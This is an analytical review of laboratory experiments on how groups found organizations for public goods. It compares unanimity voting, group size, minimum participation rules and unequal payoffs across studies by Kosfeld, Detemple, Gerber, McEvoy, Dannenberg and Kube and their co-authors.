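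If selfish players had formed an organization with exactly s* members in every round, as the theory predicts, efficiency would have been 71 percent in IF40 and 48 percent in IF65. The subjects achieved 51 and 70 percent. Holding out for everyone thus left the IF40 groups worse off than selfish players would have been, and the IF65 groups better off. In IF40, groups had little to gain from the fourth member and lost a lot when the vote failed. In IF65, a group that got everyone in did far better than one with two members. The comparison favors selfish players, since it leaves out the trouble they would have agreeing on who stays out.

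### What "all or nothing" means here

Across both treatments, the 22 groups played 440 rounds. They founded a grand organization in 169 rounds (38 percent), a partial one in 58 (13 percent) and none in 213 (48 percent). Groups founded the organization 79 percent of the time when all four players volunteered and 26 percent of the time when one, two or three did.

The tendency is strong, but about a quarter of the organizations that subjects founded had at least one outsider, and in IF65 nearly a third did. The most common outcome was that no organization formed, partly because groups took a long time to learn and partly because many attempts fell one or two volunteers short.

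The phrase describes what groups did, and individual players may have been much more willing to compromise. Under unanimity, a single "no" stops the organization, and the published tables count group decisions rather than individual votes. Groups in IF40 voted down 50 of the 65 proposals with three volunteers, which takes at least 50 "no" votes out of 195. If each failed proposal had only one objector, 74 percent of the votes in IF40 were in favor, and the same calculation gives up to 79 percent in IF65. If everyone objected whenever a proposal failed, only 23 percent of the votes in IF40 and 37 percent in IF65 were in favor. The founding rates therefore don't show whether most people would accept a free-rider.

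Kosfeld and colleagues argue in the working paper that majority voting would leave the set of possible equilibria essentially unchanged, but equilibria did not predict behavior very precisely in this experiment. If lone objectors were blocking most of the partial organizations, a majority rule would have let many more of these organizations form, and outsiders would have had less reason to join.

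### How far the result carries

The subjects, presumably mostly students, played in a university laboratory for about €12 an hour. A volunteer who voted "no" in IF40 lost only 3 points in one round out of 20, so voting "no" was an easy way to express annoyance. This experiment can't show whether people would refuse as readily when the sums were large.

The subjects also could not talk to each other. Talking could make it easier to get everyone to join, but it could also help three players agree to go ahead without the fourth.

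The four players also had the same endowment and the same return from the project, so an organization that everyone joined treated everyone equally. Kosfeld and colleagues claim strong support for Buchanan and Congleton's generality principle because subjects mostly founded organizations that bound everyone alike. This claim seems too strong. Every member had to contribute their full endowment, so subjects could choose who would be bound but could not choose a rule that treated members differently.

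Their examples from politics concern the American withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol. At the time, the Australian environment minister, Robert Hill, said he did not think the protocol would succeed without the United States. In 2006, the Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy advised its government not to follow the Kyoto criteria too tightly, partly because large countries such as the United States had not ratified. Both sound like volunteers who are reluctant to go ahead with a partial organization. Yet enough countries were willing to proceed that the protocol came into force in 2005 without the United States. Unlike in the founding game, no single country could veto it for all the others.

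## Does the result survive replication and larger groups?

The groups in Amsterdam had only four players, but most agreements that people would like to enforce involve more parties. In 2020, Detemple and Kosfeld ran the founding game again with groups of four, eight and twelve. The groups of four test whether the 2009 result holds with new subjects, and the larger groups test whether it depends on groups being small. Michael Kosfeld worked on both experiments, so the replication is not independent.

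### The 2020 experiment

The experiment was completed by 308 students from the subject pool of Goethe University Frankfurt: 56 in 14 groups of four, 120 in 15 groups of eight and 132 in 11 groups of twelve. Each group stayed together for 20 rounds. Because pandemic rules barred them from the laboratory, the subjects played from home during a Zoom meeting with cameras and microphones off. They could write to the experimenter but not to each other. Before the first round, they answered questions about the payoffs and could use a simulation page to see what members and outsiders would earn in organizations of different sizes.

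Playing at home might make people careless, but Detemple and Kosfeld cite two studies in which subjects from the same pool behaved much the same online and in a laboratory. A few people dropped out, all before the first round, and their groups did not play.

The MPCR was set lower in larger groups, at 0.6 in groups of four, 0.3 in groups of eight and 0.2 in groups of twelve. The table is for the case where outsiders contribute nothing. If nobody contributes, everyone earns 10.

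| Who joins | Members (groups of 4 / 8 / 12) | Member earns | Outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the group | 2 / 4 / 6 | 11 | 22 |
| Three quarters | 3 / 6 / 9 | 17 | 28 |
| All but one | 3 / 7 / 11 | 17 / 20 / 21 | 28 / 31 / 32 |
| Everyone | 4 / 8 / 12 | 23 | – |

The experiment paid participants €0.60 per point for only one randomly chosen round of the 20. A volunteer who voted down a three-member organization in a group of four gave up 7 points, or €4.20 if that round was chosen, so the vote cost him about 20 cents on average.

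The translated instructions for groups of twelve give the MPCR as 0.15, which contradicts the design's 0.2. They also state that each contributed point raises the group's total earnings by 2.4 points, but at 0.15 the total would rise by only 1.8. The smallest profitable organization would then have eight members instead of six, and each member of a grand organization would earn 17 points instead of 23. The 0.15 appears in the instructions of the 2023 working paper, an April 2025 draft and the published article. However, the working paper's threshold for how strongly a player in a group of twelve must dislike inequality to reject a nine-member organization, an α of 2.33, is correct only for an MPCR of 0.2.

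The 0.15 is most likely a slip in the printed instructions. If the subjects also saw 0.15 on their screens, the groups of twelve faced a worse deal than the others, and their results would show little about group size. Detemple and Kosfeld have published their data and code, so somebody could check. Most of the decline already appears in the groups of eight, which don't have this problem.

### The groups of four

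Detemple and Kosfeld write that their groups of four largely replicate the 2009 results, and the direction is certainly the same. Groups founded the organization 61 percent of the time when all four players volunteered, 44 percent when three did and 18 percent when one or two did. Organizations covered 83 percent of the group on average, whereas purely selfish players would have stopped at half.

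The pattern is weaker than in Amsterdam, though. The Frankfurt subjects were more tolerant of a single free-rider than the 2009 groups, which approved three-member organizations 23 percent of the time at the lower MPCR and 37 percent at the higher one. They also approved the grand organization less often than the 2009 groups, which did so 69 and 91 percent of the time. The gap between the two approval rates shrank from about 50 percentage points in 2009 to 16 in Frankfurt.

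Based on the published percentages, these groups founded 109 organizations in 280 rounds, and 49 of those organizations (45 percent) had at least one outsider. In the 2009 experiment, only about a quarter did. "All or nothing" is a poor description of the Frankfurt groups of four. They also improved less with practice than the 2009 groups, founding an organization in 35 percent of the first ten rounds and 43 percent of the last ten. With 14 groups, chance could account for some of these differences, and the two experiments also differed in payoffs and fees.

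### Eight and twelve players

An almost-grand organization includes at least 75 percent of the group, but not everyone. That means three members in a group of four, six or seven in a group of eight, and nine to eleven in a group of twelve. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages. An attempt is a round in which at least one player volunteered.

| | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
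|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an organization | 109 of 280 (39%) | 44 of 300 (15%) | 25 of 220 (11%) |
| Average contribution (of 10) | 5.99 | 3.17 | 2.40 |
| Attempts in which everyone volunteered | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Grand organizations approved | 60 of 99 (61%) | 30 of 35 (86%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Almost-grand organizations approved | 32 of 72 (44%) | 10 of 95 (11%) | 12 of 94 (13%) |
| Smaller organizations approved | 17 of 97 (18%) | 4 of 167 (2%) | 10 of 121 (8%) |

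Founding rates in groups of four differ reliably from those in groups of eight (p = 0.005) and twelve (p = 0.004), but those in the two larger sizes don't differ reliably from each other. Practice raised founding rates only a little. In the last ten rounds, groups of eight founded an organization 17 percent of the time and groups of twelve 15 percent.

People in the larger groups were still willing to take part. On average, 72 percent volunteered in groups of four, 64 percent in groups of eight, and 69 percent in groups of twelve, though that still left about four outsiders in a group of twelve.

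Detemple and Kosfeld write that institutions "almost never form successfully" in larger groups. In their April draft, they described the same data by saying that founding was about 45 percent more likely to fail. The draft's wording is closer to the numbers, since institutions did form in one round in seven or nine. Still, that is much less often than in groups of four, where Kosfeld and colleagues had found that organizations form frequently.

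The grand organization did no worse in larger groups once everyone had volunteered, but larger groups rarely reached that point. Only five of the 15 groups of eight ever had eight volunteers in the same round, and two of the 11 groups of twelve had twelve. The 86 percent approval rate in groups of eight therefore comes from five groups that were probably unusually cooperative, and the 60 percent rate in groups of twelve comes from five votes.

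Contributions fell by roughly half or more in the larger groups. When a group had an organization, players gave about 9 points each at every group size, so the decline comes from the rounds without one. These rounds were more common in larger groups, and players also gave less in them. They gave 3.70 points in groups of four, 2.15 in groups of eight and 1.60 in groups of twelve. If the larger groups had founded organizations just as rarely as they did, but had given 3.70 points in every round without one, average contributions would have been about 4.5 points in groups of eight and 4.3 in groups of twelve. By this rough calculation, about half of the decline comes from the missing organizations and half from lower voluntary giving.

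The lower voluntary giving is not surprising, because the experiment lowered the MPCR as it enlarged the group. A player who contributed a point on his own lost 0.4 points in a group of four, 0.7 in a group of eight and 0.8 in a group of twelve. Detemple and Kosfeld had a good reason to lower the MPCR. At a constant 0.6, each member of an eleven-member organization would earn 65 points, and would lose far more by voting it down than a member of a three-member organization would. A falling MPCR is realistic if the same world is split among more countries, because each country then receives a smaller share of the benefits of its own effort. If additional parties join and nobody's benefit shrinks, a constant MPCR would be more realistic, and group size might have a quite different effect.

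There was also no control treatment in which groups couldn't found an organization. Detemple and Kosfeld acknowledge that they therefore can't isolate how the option to found one affected contributions. The data don't show whether it helped groups of eight or twelve.

### One "no" among seven or eleven votes

Detemple and Kosfeld also looked at the individual votes, which the 2009 tables leave out. Of the 254 subjects who voted on at least one almost-grand organization, 122 (48 percent) voted yes every time. Another 50 (20 percent), whom Detemple and Kosfeld call naysayers, voted no every time. The rest voted both ways. So most subjects were willing, at least some of the time, to go ahead without the last one or two players.

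Naysayers made up 19 percent of these voters in groups of four, 24 percent in groups of eight and 16 percent in groups of twelve, but these differences are not statistically significant. They voted for the grand organization at least 96 percent of the time at every group size, so they were not against organizations as such. They did not differ noticeably from other subjects in age, sex, field of study or mistakes on the control questions. They expected 55 percent of the group to volunteer, while other subjects expected 68 percent, so disappointed hopes don't seem to explain their votes. The label is a little loose, because it also covers subjects who voted on only one almost-grand organization and rejected it.

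A larger group is more likely to contain at least one naysayer. Among the groups that voted on an almost-grand organization, 42 percent of the groups of four had at least one, as did 77 percent of the groups of eight and 90 percent of the groups of twelve. These shares are close to the 51, 76 and 88 percent expected if the 50 naysayers, who are 16 percent of all 308 subjects, were scattered at random.

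Under unanimity, one naysayer is enough to block the organization. Suppose that each volunteer has a 20 percent chance of being a naysayer and that everybody else votes yes. The chance that none of three volunteers is a naysayer is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. For seven volunteers it is 21 percent, and for eleven it is 9 percent. The next table compares these predictions with the votes.

| Volunteers | Predicted approval | Actual approval |
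|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 51% | 44% |
| 6 of 8 | 26% | 10% |
| 7 of 8 | 21% | 12% |
| 9 of 12 | 13% | 6% |
| 11 of 12 | 9% | 28% |

In the first four rows, the actual rate is lower than predicted, presumably because people who are not naysayers sometimes vote no too. In the last row, it is three times the predicted rate. Only eight groups had exactly eleven volunteers, so this could be luck, but the individual votes show where the difference comes from. With one player missing, 76 percent of the volunteers voted yes in groups of four, 70 percent in groups of eight and 90 percent in groups of twelve. If votes were independent, these shares would produce approval rates of 44, 8 and 31 percent, close to the actual 44, 12 and 28.

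The veto arithmetic therefore works, but the share of yes votes that goes into it differed between group sizes (76 versus 90 percent). Detemple and Kosfeld conclude that group size does not change people's preferences, because this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). That is a fair reading of a small sample, but the data don't rule out that people mind one free-rider less when there are eleven other players, as inequality aversion predicts.

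Detemple and Kosfeld also report that, among groups of the same size, those with a naysayer approved fewer almost-grand organizations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the correlation follows mostly from the definition of a naysayer. A naysayer is a subject who voted down every almost-grand organization he could have joined, so his group must have failed to approve one whenever he volunteered. The better evidence is that the share of naysayers stayed at about a fifth while the approval rate dropped.

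### Why didn't the outsiders give in?

In some of the 2009 groups, the missing player joined after the others refused to form an organization without them. This was less common in larger groups. After a group voted down an almost-grand organization, an outsider volunteered in the next round 45 percent of the time in groups of four, but only 28 percent of the time in groups of eight and twelve.

Their chances of profiting from free-riding don't explain this. Suppose Dan is the only outsider in a group of eight and earns the group's average whenever a vote fails. If he joins, the vote passes 86 percent of the time and he can expect about 21.6 points. If he stays out, the other seven go ahead 12 percent of the time and he can expect about 15.2. In a group of four, he can expect 19.9 points if he joins and 20.9 if he doesn't. So a lone outsider in a group of eight had much more to gain from joining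 than one in a group of four, even if 86 percent is too optimistic for most groups.

But Dan often wasn't the only outsider. If two players are missing from a group of eight and only Dan changes his mind, the group has seven volunteers and will probably fail again. Detemple and Kosfeld reject this explanation. They argue that if larger groups merely had trouble getting several outsiders to switch at once, each outsider would still switch as often as in a small group. This doesn't quite follow, because an outsider who foresees the trouble has less reason to switch, though he also has little to lose by volunteering, since he can still vote no. Detemple and Kosfeld's figure of 28 percent combines rounds with one outsider and rounds with two or three. Comparing only the rounds with one outsider would be a cleaner test.

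The volunteers also matter more than Detemple and Kosfeld suggest. After a rejection, 86 percent of them volunteered again in groups of four, 89 percent in groups of eight and 92 percent in groups of twelve. Because these rates are high, Detemple and Kosfeld attribute the lack of grand organizations to the outsiders. But everybody has to volunteer in the same round, and larger groups have more volunteers who might drop out, just as they have more people who can vote no. If the decisions are independent, all three volunteers return 64 percent of the time, all seven 44 percent and all eleven 40 percent. With one outsider, the chance that everybody volunteers in the next round is 29 percent in a group of four, 12 percent in a group of eight and 11 percent in a group of twelve. Even if outsiders in the larger groups had switched 45 percent of the time, the chance would have been only 20 percent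 in groups of eight and 18 percent in groups of twelve.

In the larger groups, the rarity of full participation prevented at least as many organizations as vetoes did. If groups of eight had drawn grand, almost-grand and smaller sets of volunteers as often as groups of four, but had kept their own approval rates, they would have founded an organization in about 35 percent of attempts instead of 15 percent. If they had kept their own sets of volunteers, but approved almost-grand organizations 44 percent of the time, they would have founded one in about 26 percent of attempts. For groups of twelve, the two figures are 29 and 25 percent, although the first relies on the five votes mentioned above.

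It isn't clear why the outsiders didn't join. They underestimated the number of volunteers 39 percent of the time in groups of four, 57 percent in groups of eight and 68 percent in groups of twelve. Part of this increase is automatic, because an exact guess is harder when there are more possible answers. The volunteers' own guesses were also too low more often in larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld find it surprising that outsiders who saw more volunteers than they had expected didn't join them in the next round. They suggest that members of larger groups may feel less social pressure and may find it easier to excuse themselves, but they did not test either idea.

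### Fairness or the voting rule?

In 2009, Kosfeld and his co-authors presented fairness as a force that helps groups reach the grand organization. In their 2023 working paper, Detemple and Kosfeld called social preferences "a double-edged sword". They argued that people in groups of twelve care about inequality as much as people in groups of four, but that in the larger groups this concern blocks organizations without bringing in more members.

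By April 2025, the title no longer mentioned fairness, and the abstract named the voting rule and the outsiders' growing reluctance as the obstacles. The published article keeps that explanation, attributing the rejection of organizations to the unanimity rule combined with preferences that are equally divided at every group size. It also says inequality aversion might not be the main motive for the no votes.

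The two readings are largely compatible. Some people refuse to pay for free-riders, and unanimity gives each of them a veto. The newer version is more cautious, which seems right because the experiment recorded votes, not motives. It also emphasizes the voting rule, which people could change. When only one player was missing, 70 to 90 percent of volunteers voted yes, so most of these organizations would have passed under a majority rule if people had volunteered and voted the same way.

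That last condition matters a lot, since a majority rule would also weaken outsiders' reason to join, and the experiment didn't include any other voting rule. Detemple and Kosfeld also point out that a majority can bind a reluctant minority only if an existing authority backs it, and many groups have no such authority. They contrast the European Emissions Trading System, which relies on majority votes backed by existing institutions, with the Paris Agreement, which gave up formal enforcement in favor of voluntary targets. A club without such an authority can let objectors leave, but they then become outsiders.

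### Large groups outside the laboratory

Some much larger groups do organize themselves. Detemple and Kosfeld mention a field study of communal resources in which groups of 60 to 80 households had the highest success rate. If the veto arithmetic applied to them directly, with a fifth of the households refusing to tolerate a single free-rider, they would almost never agree unanimously unless every household took part.

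The comparison is not straightforward, because field researchers mostly see the groups that survived. A village organization may also be large because it worked. But the experiment removed much of what real groups rely on. Villagers can talk to each other, know who is holding out and often have an existing council, while the subjects in Frankfurt were anonymous, could not talk and had about an hour.

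## Would a fixed participation rule work better?

In the founding game, the volunteers vote after the count, when Dan has already stayed out and they would only lose points by refusing to go ahead. A minimum participation rule takes that decision away from them by setting beforehand how many players must join before the agreement binds anyone. Almost all international environmental treaties contain such a rule.

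### Why a minimum keeps people in

In this example, four players have 20 points each, the MPCR is 0.4 and the organization costs nothing to run. Anybody who joins must give all 20 points if the organization forms. The table shows what Dan earns, assuming that outsiders keep their points and that nobody contributes if no organization forms.

| Others who join | Four required: Dan joins | Four required: Dan stays out | Three required: Dan joins | Three required: Dan stays out |
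|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Two | 20 | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| Three | 32 | 20 | 32 | 44 |

When the rule requires all four, joining is never worse for Dan, and it earns him 12 points more if the other three join. He doesn't need to guess what they will do, and he has no way to earn 44. When the rule requires only three, he should join if exactly two of the others join, because the organization would fail without him, and stay out if all three join.

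A minimum works because, when exactly the required number have joined, the organization fails if any one of them leaves. Dannenberg and Gallier give the standard prediction that players join if the organization depends on them and stay out otherwise, so the required number join and the organization always forms. That seems too optimistic when the minimum is three of four players, because the rule doesn't determine which player can stay out. If each player joins at random with the same probability, that probability is one half in equilibrium, and the organization forms only 31 percent of the time.

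A fixed minimum doesn't guarantee success even in theory. If Dan expects nobody else to join, his own choice changes nothing, so nobody joining is also an equilibrium. But when the minimum is all four players, this equilibrium is fragile, because no player can lose by joining.

The players must also be unable to change the rule. If the rule requires four members and only Anna, Ben and Clara have joined, each of them would gain 4 points by lowering the requirement to three. If Dan expects them to lower it, he has the same reason to stay out as in the founding game. In the laboratory the experimenter enforces the rule, but parties who set their own rule can often change it.

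Requiring everyone to join also suits people who dislike inequality, because nobody ends up ahead. With a minimum of three, a player whose α (how much he dislikes being behind) is above 0.6 would rather have no organization than be one of three members. The threshold in the 2009 game was 0.48, and the difference is due entirely to the running cost.

### Four, three, or four and then three

Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, tested these rules at the University of Hamburg with the payoffs in the table. In one treatment, all four players had to join. In another, three were enough. In the third, all four had to join at first, and if that failed, everyone decided again with a minimum of three. There was no vote, so players who said yes were committed.

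The subjects were 196 students, mostly undergraduates, with 17 groups under the full requirement and 16 under each of the other rules. Groups stayed together for ten rounds. The experimenters paid subjects for one randomly chosen round, and the average subject earned €13.

| | All four required | Three required | Four, then three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an organization | 57% | 44% | 53% |
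| …of all four players | 57% | 9% | 35% |
| …of three players | – | 35% | 18% |
| Average contribution (of 20) | 13.6 | 9.3 | 12.4 |

The founding rates don't differ reliably, as Gerber and colleagues had predicted. A lower threshold is easier to meet, but fewer people try to meet it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Contributions were reliably lower when three members were enough. The organizations were smaller, and their outsiders gave only 2.5 points on average.

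When the rule required three members, the organization often failed to form, so even players who stayed out averaged only 27.1 points. When the rule required full participation, players averaged 28.2.

Gerber and colleagues conclude that weakening the requirement does not produce more organizations. The weaker rule showed no overall advantage in their data, but with 16 or 17 groups per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

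The difference between the two rules also changed over time, which the average doesn't show. According to the round-by-round record in the working paper, 12 of the 16 groups with a minimum of three founded an organization in the first round, compared with 7 of the 17 groups that needed all four members. A gap this large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time, so the lower minimum probably helped at first. In the second round, only 4 of the 16 groups with a minimum of three founded an organization, and after that the number stayed between six and eight. By the last round, the groups that needed all four members founded organizations more often, with 10 of 17 doing so compared with 7 of 16.

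Dannenberg and Gallier give a different account of the weaker rule, in which organizations formed in 63 percent of cases in the first round and participation fell to 33 percent in the last. But both figures match the share of players who were members. Organizations formed more often than that, in 75 percent of cases in the first round and 44 percent in the last.

The drop probably occurred because people disliked the organization they had joined. With a minimum of three, subjects were less likely to join after a round in which their group had founded a three-member organization. In most of the experiments the survey covers, people come to favor the rules with experience. For example, when players move between communities whose benefits go only to their members, the share choosing enforcement rises from 43 percent in the first round to 84 percent in the last. With a minimum of three, however,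 outsiders keep their advantage, and people learn to want it as they gain experience.

Whether the early or late rounds matter more depends on the case. An agreement that a group can attempt only once is perhaps closer to the first round, where the lower bar did well. But four of the 12 groups that succeeded in that round had four members, so at least some of the early success came from players who had not yet seen that they could stay out. Coordination also often failed in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (2009), where subjects played only once and a project needed a minimum size to go ahead. The minimums that the experimenters imposed were useless at best and often harmful, though they applied to the size of the project and not to the number of members.

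### What the fallback did

In the third treatment, a group could lower its own requirement if its first attempt failed. The first attempt, which needed all four players, succeeded in only about a third of rounds, compared with 57 percent when the same requirement had no fallback. A player who knows that the group will try again with a lower requirement can refuse the first time and hope to free-ride the second time.

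The second attempt also did poorly, succeeding about 30 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when three members were enough from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the others take a failed first attempt as a sign that somebody intends to free-ride. People with a strong dislike of inequality may then refuse to go on.

Together the two attempts produced nearly as many organizations as the full requirement alone, and contributions were not reliably lower. The fallback therefore made little overall difference in a group of four. It let some groups form an organization after a failed first attempt, but it had also helped to cause those failures.

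### Compared with voting after the count

The full requirement in Hamburg and the IF40 version of the 2009 game had the same MPCR, endowment and group size. In the first ten rounds of IF40, groups founded a grand organization in 25 of 110 cases (23 percent). In Hamburg, with the full requirement fixed in advance, groups founded one 57 percent of the time.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the two laboratories used different payment rules and running costs differed slightly. But the result makes sense, since many early groups in the founding game failed at the vote even when everyone had volunteered. Under a fixed requirement, each player decides only once and has the same protection as under the vote, because the requirement never binds him unless the others have joined.

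Gerber and colleagues also use their data to argue against the 2009 result. They classify 25 to 31 percent of their subjects as strongly averse to being behind, and write that only a majority of such players could explain the 2009 groups' refusals. But a minority can block most organizations under unanimity, as the naysayers in Frankfurt did, so a similar minority could have produced both results.

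The minority has a different effect when three members are enough and nobody votes. Suppose Clara refuses to pay for a free-rider. Under the unanimity rule, her refusal stops the organization from forming. Under a minimum of three, the other three go ahead without her, and she becomes the free-rider herself. She then behaves just like a selfish player who hopes the others will pay, and the classification doesn't separate the two because it relies mostly on who rarely joined.

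### When the players choose the minimum

The experimenters in Hamburg chose the participation rule, but in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) let groups of six choose it themselves. Each player had 10 points and could contribute all or none of them. In the basic version, each contributor added 4.5 points to everybody's earnings, so each player earned 27 points if everyone contributed and 10 if nobody did.

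In the other version, only the first three contributions increased the project's return. A group earned the most, 111 points in total, if three players contributed (13.5 points each) and three kept their points (23.5 each). If all six contributed, each earned 13.5 and the group earned only 81. Members of a six-player organization earned exactly as much as members of a three-player one, so the three extra contributions only lowered the earnings of the players who made them.

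The players first voted on the minimum. For 60 seconds they could see each other's current choices and change their own, and the number with the most votes won. They then joined or declined one at a time, and could see how many others had done so. Each player therefore knew when the organization depended on him, which removed most of the guesswork that players in Hamburg faced.

| | Project pays for all six | Project pays for the first three |
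|---|---|---|
| Most common minimum | Six (86 of 120 rounds) | Three (59 of 120 rounds) |
| Organization formed under it | 82 of 86 (95%) | 28 of 59 (47%) |
| Organization formed under any minimum | 102 of 120 (85%) | 57 of 120 (48%) |

When everyone's contribution counted, groups usually demanded full participation and almost always got it. When only three contributions counted, they still demanded it in 31 rounds and achieved it in 22. In those rounds, the players gave up 30 points as a group so that nobody earned more than the others.

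With a minimum of three members, the organization failed to form in 31 of 59 rounds, even though the players could see that their choices were decisive. In 18 of those 31 rounds, the player who blocked it had voted for the minimum of three. A selfish player would not block it, since he would give up 13.5 points for 10. McEvoy and colleagues explain that a player who strongly dislikes earning less than others may vote for three because he hopes to be an outsider, then refuse to join when he learns that he would have to be a member.

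There is a simpler possible explanation. The groups stayed together for 20 rounds, so a player who refuses in one round may get somebody else to take the losing role in a later one. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, and either would make it hard to reach a participation minimum smaller than the whole group.

McEvoy and colleagues compare their average efficiency of 87.5 percent with 60.5 percent in the 2009 experiment, but the two figures use different scales. The first divides the group's earnings by the maximum, so a group in which nobody contributes scores 37 percent rather than the zero it would score on the 2009 scale. On the 2009 scale, their groups reached 80 percent. That is still much better than the 2009 groups, but with only 12 groups in the whole experiment, six in each version, the exact size of the advantage means little.

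### Asking less of each member

A club can also make joining easier by demanding less from its members. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested this with 500 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. There was no minimum number of members, so a player who joined had to contribute even if almost nobody else joined. Each extra unit cost a player more than the one before. A selfish player did best by giving 5 units, whatever the others did, and the group did best if everyone gave 50.

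One treatment required members to contribute the amount that was best for the members as a group. Another required only half of that. In a third, each member proposed a minimum contribution after seeing how many had joined, and the smallest proposal became binding for all members. One control group had no organization, and in the other all ten people had to take part in the proposals.

| | Average members (of 10) | Average contribution |
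|---|---|---|
| No organization | – | 12.3 |
| Full duty | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Half duty | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Members propose the duty | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| All ten must take part and propose | 10 | 22.1 |

The theory predicted three members under the full duty and six under the half duty. But the half duty attracted no extra members, so the group contributed less. Letting members set their own duty worked better than either fixed duty, plausibly because a member who sees few others in the organization can propose a small duty and join with little risk.

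This worked partly by weakening the agreement. Larger organizations set required contributions further below the level that would have been best for their members. People were also less likely to join after a round with a strict requirement. *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), the later version of the study, emphasizes this trade-off and finds voluntary coalitions less effective than compulsory participation.

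Changing how members vote on their duty doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compared three voting rules inside a coalition (unanimity, a qualified majority and a simple majority) and found no significant difference in the group's welfare.

### Everyone, or most?

Requiring everyone to join exploits nobody and leaves nobody a reason to wait. Nobody has to work out who gets to stay out, and people who hate free-riders can join without reservations. But a full requirement also lets any one player block the agreement, whether out of stubbornness, confusion or mere pessimism about the others. With a lower participation requirement, the rest can go on without that player.

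The requirement affects how many people join. Dannenberg and Gallier describe another experiment by McEvoy, with different co-authors, in which groups of ten needed either six members or all ten. When six were enough, 73 percent of players joined in the first round and 65 percent in the last. When all ten were needed, 98 percent joined in the first round and 93 percent in the last. In Magdeburg, where there was no minimum, only about 35 percent joined under the full duty. The payoffs differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the theory of the pivotal member predicts this pattern.

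A rule that requires all ten players to join fails if even one holds out, so more joining doesn't always mean more organizations. If players decide independently, all ten join 82 percent of the time when the joining rate is 98 percent, but only 48 percent of the time when it is 93 percent. A minimum of six would succeed 90 percent of the time in the first round and 75 percent in the last. Players in this experiment could see each other's decisions as they were made, so those decisions were not independent and the true figures were probably different.

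Founding an organization more often doesn't necessarily raise contributions, either. Members in that experiment could break their promise and risk a fine, and by the last round only about 62 percent kept it under each rule. With broken promises also counted, the rough calculation gives about seven contributors out of ten under the full requirement in the first round, and fewer than six under the lower one. In the last round, it gives about three under each rule.

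The same kind of calculation can extend the Hamburg results to larger groups. The founding rates in Hamburg match what we would expect if each player joined 87 percent of the time when the rule required everyone to join, and 58 percent of the time when it required three quarters of the group.

| Group size | Everyone required | Three quarters required |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 44% |
| 8 | 33% | 28% |
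| 12 | 19% | 19% |

Both rules do worse as the group grows, and the full requirement would fall behind the other rule in groups of more than about twelve players. These figures assume that people join at the same rate whatever the size of the group, which is doubtful. In the experiment with groups of ten, people joined more often than assumed under both rules.

For groups of four to six players who all gain equally, the data favor requiring everyone to join. In Hamburg, this rule produced at least as many organizations as the weaker rule, and the organizations were larger. Groups of six usually chose it when every contribution counted. With ten players, requiring everyone still brings in more people, but the weaker rule probably leads to more organizations once players have some experience, and contributions end up similar under both. None of these experiments tested a fixed rule in a group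 larger than ten.

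## What happens when members gain unequally?

In the experiments described so far, every player got the same return from the project, so a rule that made everyone give everything also left everyone with the same earnings. Outside the laboratory, some parties usually gain more than others, as countries do from climate protection. A rule that requires equal contributions then leaves some members with less than others, and they may reject it even if nobody free-rides.

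In *Institution Formation and Cooperation with Heterogeneous Agents*, Kube, Schaube and colleagues (2014) tested this at the University of Bonn with a version of the founding game without outsiders. Groups of three vote on whether to found an organization that binds all three players. If anyone votes no, the organization is not founded and each player chooses freely how much to give.

### Two ways to divide the duties

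Each player has 20 points, and the organization costs nothing to run. In some groups, all three players have an MPCR of 2/3. In others, Anna and Ben have an MPCR of 3/4 and Clara has one of 1/2. Either way, each contributed point earns the group 2 points in total.

The experimenters fixed what the organization would require, and the players could only accept or reject those terms. Under equal duties, all three players had to give 20 points. Under unequal duties, two had to give 20 and the third only 8. The player who owed 8 was Clara in the unequal groups and was chosen at random in the identical groups.

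If Anna, Ben and Clara all give 20 points, the project holds 60 and pays Anna and Ben 45 each and Clara 30. If Clara gives only 8, the project holds 48. Anna and Ben then earn 36 each, and so does Clara, who gets 24 from the project and keeps 12.

| | Equal duties (20, 20, 20) | Unequal duties (20, 20, 8) | No organization, nobody gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical players | 40 each | 32, 32 and 44 | 20 each |
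| Unequal players | 45, 45 and 30 | 36 each | 20 each |

In every organization in the table, each player earns at least 10 points more than if nobody contributed, so selfish players should approve all four. Players who dislike inequality may reject some of them. Under equal duties, Clara would earn 15 points less than either Anna or Ben. By the formula that Kosfeld and colleagues used, she votes no if her α (how much she minds earning less than others) is above 0.67 and she expects nobody to contribute after a failed vote.

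The experiment had 282 subjects in groups that stayed together for 20 rounds, with 15 or 16 groups in each treatment. Two control treatments had no vote, one with identical players and one with unequal players.

### How they voted

| | Identical players, equal duties | Identical players, unequal duties | Unequal players, equal duties | Unequal players, unequal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes votes | 95% | 54% | 84% | 91% |
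| Organization founded | 87% | 27% | 56% | 77% |
| Average contribution (of 20) | 18.2 | 11.4 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| Average contribution without a vote | 10.7 | 10.7 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

More than 90 percent of votes were in favor when the organization equalized earnings. When it didn't, support depended on the player's position. With unequal players and equal duties, 96 percent of votes from players like Anna and Ben were in favor, compared with 60 percent from players like Clara. With identical players and unequal duties, 46 percent of all votes were against.

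The same 20-20-8 rule was popular in one setting and unpopular in the other, a difference significant at the 1 percent level. People seem to judge a rule by what everyone ends up with, not only by whether its duties are equal.

Because a single "no" blocks the organization, Clara's vote largely decides the outcome under equal duties. Anna and Ben each voted yes 96 percent of the time, and Clara 60 percent. If the votes were independent, these rates would produce an organization 55 percent of the time, and the actual figure was 56 percent. If Clara had voted yes as often as Anna and Ben, the figure would have been about 88 percent.

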